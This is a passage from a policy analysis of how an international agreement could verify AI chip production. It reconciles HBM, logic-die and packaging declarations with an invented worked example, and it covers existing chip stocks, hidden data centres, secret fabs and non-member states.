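- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
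- national intelligence

Each of the six verification methods is meant to verify compliance by itself. The methods that rely on people are nearly ready, but Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the technical ones until much more research is done. Ansari likewise finds that the hardware a treaty most needs is the least mature. He cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

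*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers both data centres and fabs. Inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to work out the most chips it could make. That limit would be loose, since many of the wafers may be for phones. Inspectors could still use it to detect a fab whose declared output exceeded what its machines could produce, or a building with machines but no declared output.

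Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, as having one of the broadest sets of measures. It combines inspections of fabs and data centres with production tracking, a chip registry, satellites and whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, adds a chain of custody, in which firms record each transfer of a component along the supply chain.

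A worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips, which Barnett and colleagues discuss, would be a simpler rule and easier to verify. Satellites and electricity meters can show whether a fab is running, so inspectors wouldn't need to count anything. The cost would be very high, though. The same fabs also make phone processors, so governments would have to either close those lines too or send in inspectors after all.

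### Reconciling the declarations

An inspectorate that receives figures for several stages can check them against one another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* does a similar calculation, working back from the number of chips each company produced to the number of parts those chips needed, then comparing the result with world supply.

Suppose a country makes one kind of accelerator, with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. All the figures here are invented. In one year it processes 60,000 logic wafers with 50 working dies each, makes 12 million HBM stacks and starts 1.5 million packages, of which 80 per cent work. Each stage implies the same output:

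- Logic: 60,000 × 50 ÷ 2 × 0.8 = 1.2 million
- HBM: 12 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 1.2 million
- Packaging: 1.5 million × 0.8 = 1.2 million

The country wants to hide 200,000 accelerators, so it declares only 1 million. The table shows what inspectors would calculate if the country also falsified its HBM figure or its package yield.

| Declaration | Output implied by logic | By HBM | By packaging | Declared output |
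|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 10 million HBM stacks instead of 12 million | 1.2 million | 1 million | 1.2 million | 1 million |
| A package yield of 67 per cent instead of 80 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |

In the second row, inspectors who checked only HBM would find nothing wrong, because the two false figures agree. Checking logic and packaging as well would reveal the false declaration. In the third row, the country reports every input truthfully, and the accounts balance because all three calculations use the same false yield.

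The best protection against a falsely reported yield is to count the failed packages. The country's reported yield of 67 per cent implies 500,000 failed packages, but it has only 300,000. Under MIRI's draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. If that rule also covered failed packages, the country would have to show inspectors 200,000 more than it has. It might try to pass off dummies, so inspectors would need to open a sample.

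Genuine uncertainty about yields also leaves room for cheating. If inspectors know only that the package yield is between 75 and 85 per cent, 12 million stacks imply between 1.13 million and 1.28 million accelerators, so a declaration of 1 million is clearly too low. Estimates based on logic wafers are less precise, because inspectors must also estimate how many dies work. With 45 to 55 working dies on each wafer, the range widens to between 1.01 million and 1.4 million, and a declaration of 1 million is only just below it. Counting finished HBM stacks and tested dies is therefore better than counting wafers.

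Delays between production stages can also look like cheating. If a country doubles its production every year and a memory wafer takes five months to become part of an accelerator, the country starts about a third more wafers each month than it used for the accelerators it finishes that month. Inspectors have to match each month's accelerators to the wafers they came from.

Even a good reconciliation can't enforce a limit as low as MIRI's. A yield uncertainty of 5 percentage points on 1.5 million packages amounts to 75,000 accelerators. If each has half the computing power of an H100, they could do 10²⁴ operations in less than a day. Reconciliation is much better suited to a cap on a country's total computing power, where an error of a few per cent may be tolerable.

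### Chips that already exist

Monitoring production reveals nothing about chips made before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI on 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of these could be traced with better records, but roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

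Old chips will gradually matter less. If the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the ratio of a hidden stock's computing power to annual production will fall to about a sixth of its original value in two years. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, which does not fall when others buy more. They are right about a ban on large training runs, but the ratio would matter more under an agreement that aimed only to preserve a balance between two countries.

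MIRI's draft gives states 120 days to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and requires them to update the register every 90 days after that. The timeline in its appendix is less optimistic, with states expected to register clusters of 10,000 or more on the first day, clusters of 100 by about the hundredth day, and the smallest only in the second year.

Hidden clusters are even harder to monitor. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can usually recognise a data centre with 10,000 H100s by its large cooling plant. A data centre with 1,000 has cooling like that of a hotel or hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. A state could therefore hide several hundred times as many chips as MIRI's limit allows, and 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in 12 days. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies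 may do better, but it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building.

Smuggled chips also raise a legal problem. To declare all its chips, China would have to include several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that its companies obtained in breach of US law. Unless the US government promised not to punish them, those companies would have good reason not to report the chips. Existing export controls could therefore make an honest declaration less likely.

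### Chips without HBM and secret fabs

An agreement that counted only HBM would miss accelerators that use slower memory, which make up about half of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. It would also give every member a reason to design more of them. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could recognise today's AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM and partly by circuits specialised for AI arithmetic. Inspectors can find those circuits at a logic fab whatever memory the chip uses.

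Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret fabs for leading AI chips infeasible for now because the plants are too large and complex. Besides lithography machines, a fab needs many other tools, very clean air and a great deal of power, water and skilled labour. The lithography machines would not be the obstacle, since a handful could print the wafers for a million Ascends a year and Chinese fabs already have hundreds. A secret production line inside a declared fab seems more likely than a secret fab.

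A register of lithography machines would help inspectors verify an international agreement on AI chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, assumes an agreement under which states declare their AI chips and the machines that make them. China has only a few hundred lithography machines, so inspectors could visit every one. They would then have to check what each machine was printing by sampling unfinished wafers, which would reveal some of the fab's secrets.

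### States outside the agreement

A treaty between only the United States and China would leave out South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Without production records from companies there, inspectors couldn't tell how many chips and parts had entered either country.

Taiwan is the most awkward case, because Beijing would object to it signing as a state. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects under a three-way arrangement with Taiwan and the United States, even though Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. TSMC's fabs could come under a similar arrangement.

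For other countries, the main incentive to join would be access to chips. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. MIRI's draft agreement would set a presumption against selling chips and chipmaking equipment to any state outside it. Both proposals would give members the same kind of leverage as an export control, so that leverage would last only until outsiders could make the chips themselves.

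### The case for two stages

HBM and logic are the best pair of stages for counting new chips. HBM gives the more precise count of the most powerful accelerators, while logic covers accelerators that don't use HBM. If one input becomes plentiful enough to make far more chips than are actually produced, the other can still put a useful upper limit on the count. A cheater also has to falsify the records and physical stocks of two industries.

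That last advantage is greatest when the two industries are in different countries. Suppose inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of detecting a false declaration at each stage. If the chances are independent, checking both stages gives an 84 per cent chance of detecting at least one false declaration (1 − 0.4²). If one government coordinates the declarations so that both succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 60 per cent. The Chinese government could give orders to both SMIC and CXMT if it wanted to hide chips made from their dies and memory, so the second check would add less in China than it would for chips that combine Taiwanese logic with Korean memory.

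Monitoring a logic fab would be expensive, since most of its wafers are not for AI. Inspectors could reduce the work by recording every design but tracking only large dies and those with circuits for AI. Packaging would be a cheaper second stage to monitor, but it gives less warning and depends on the same uncertain yield. A treaty would also need registers of data centres to cover chips already made, whichever stages it monitored.

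The United States and China were far from such an agreement in December 2026. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and the US government had kept national-security controls out of the September talks. Neither government was likely to admit the other's inspectors to its most advanced fabs under those conditions.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their treaty didn't exist and proposed starting with limited declarations about AI hardware. Annual totals for HBM stacks and advanced logic wafers would be a sensible first exchange. Each government could compare the totals with its own intelligence without sending anyone into a fab. If the two sides later added yields, several years of figures would make it harder for either to claim a sudden rise in failures after a binding limit took effect.
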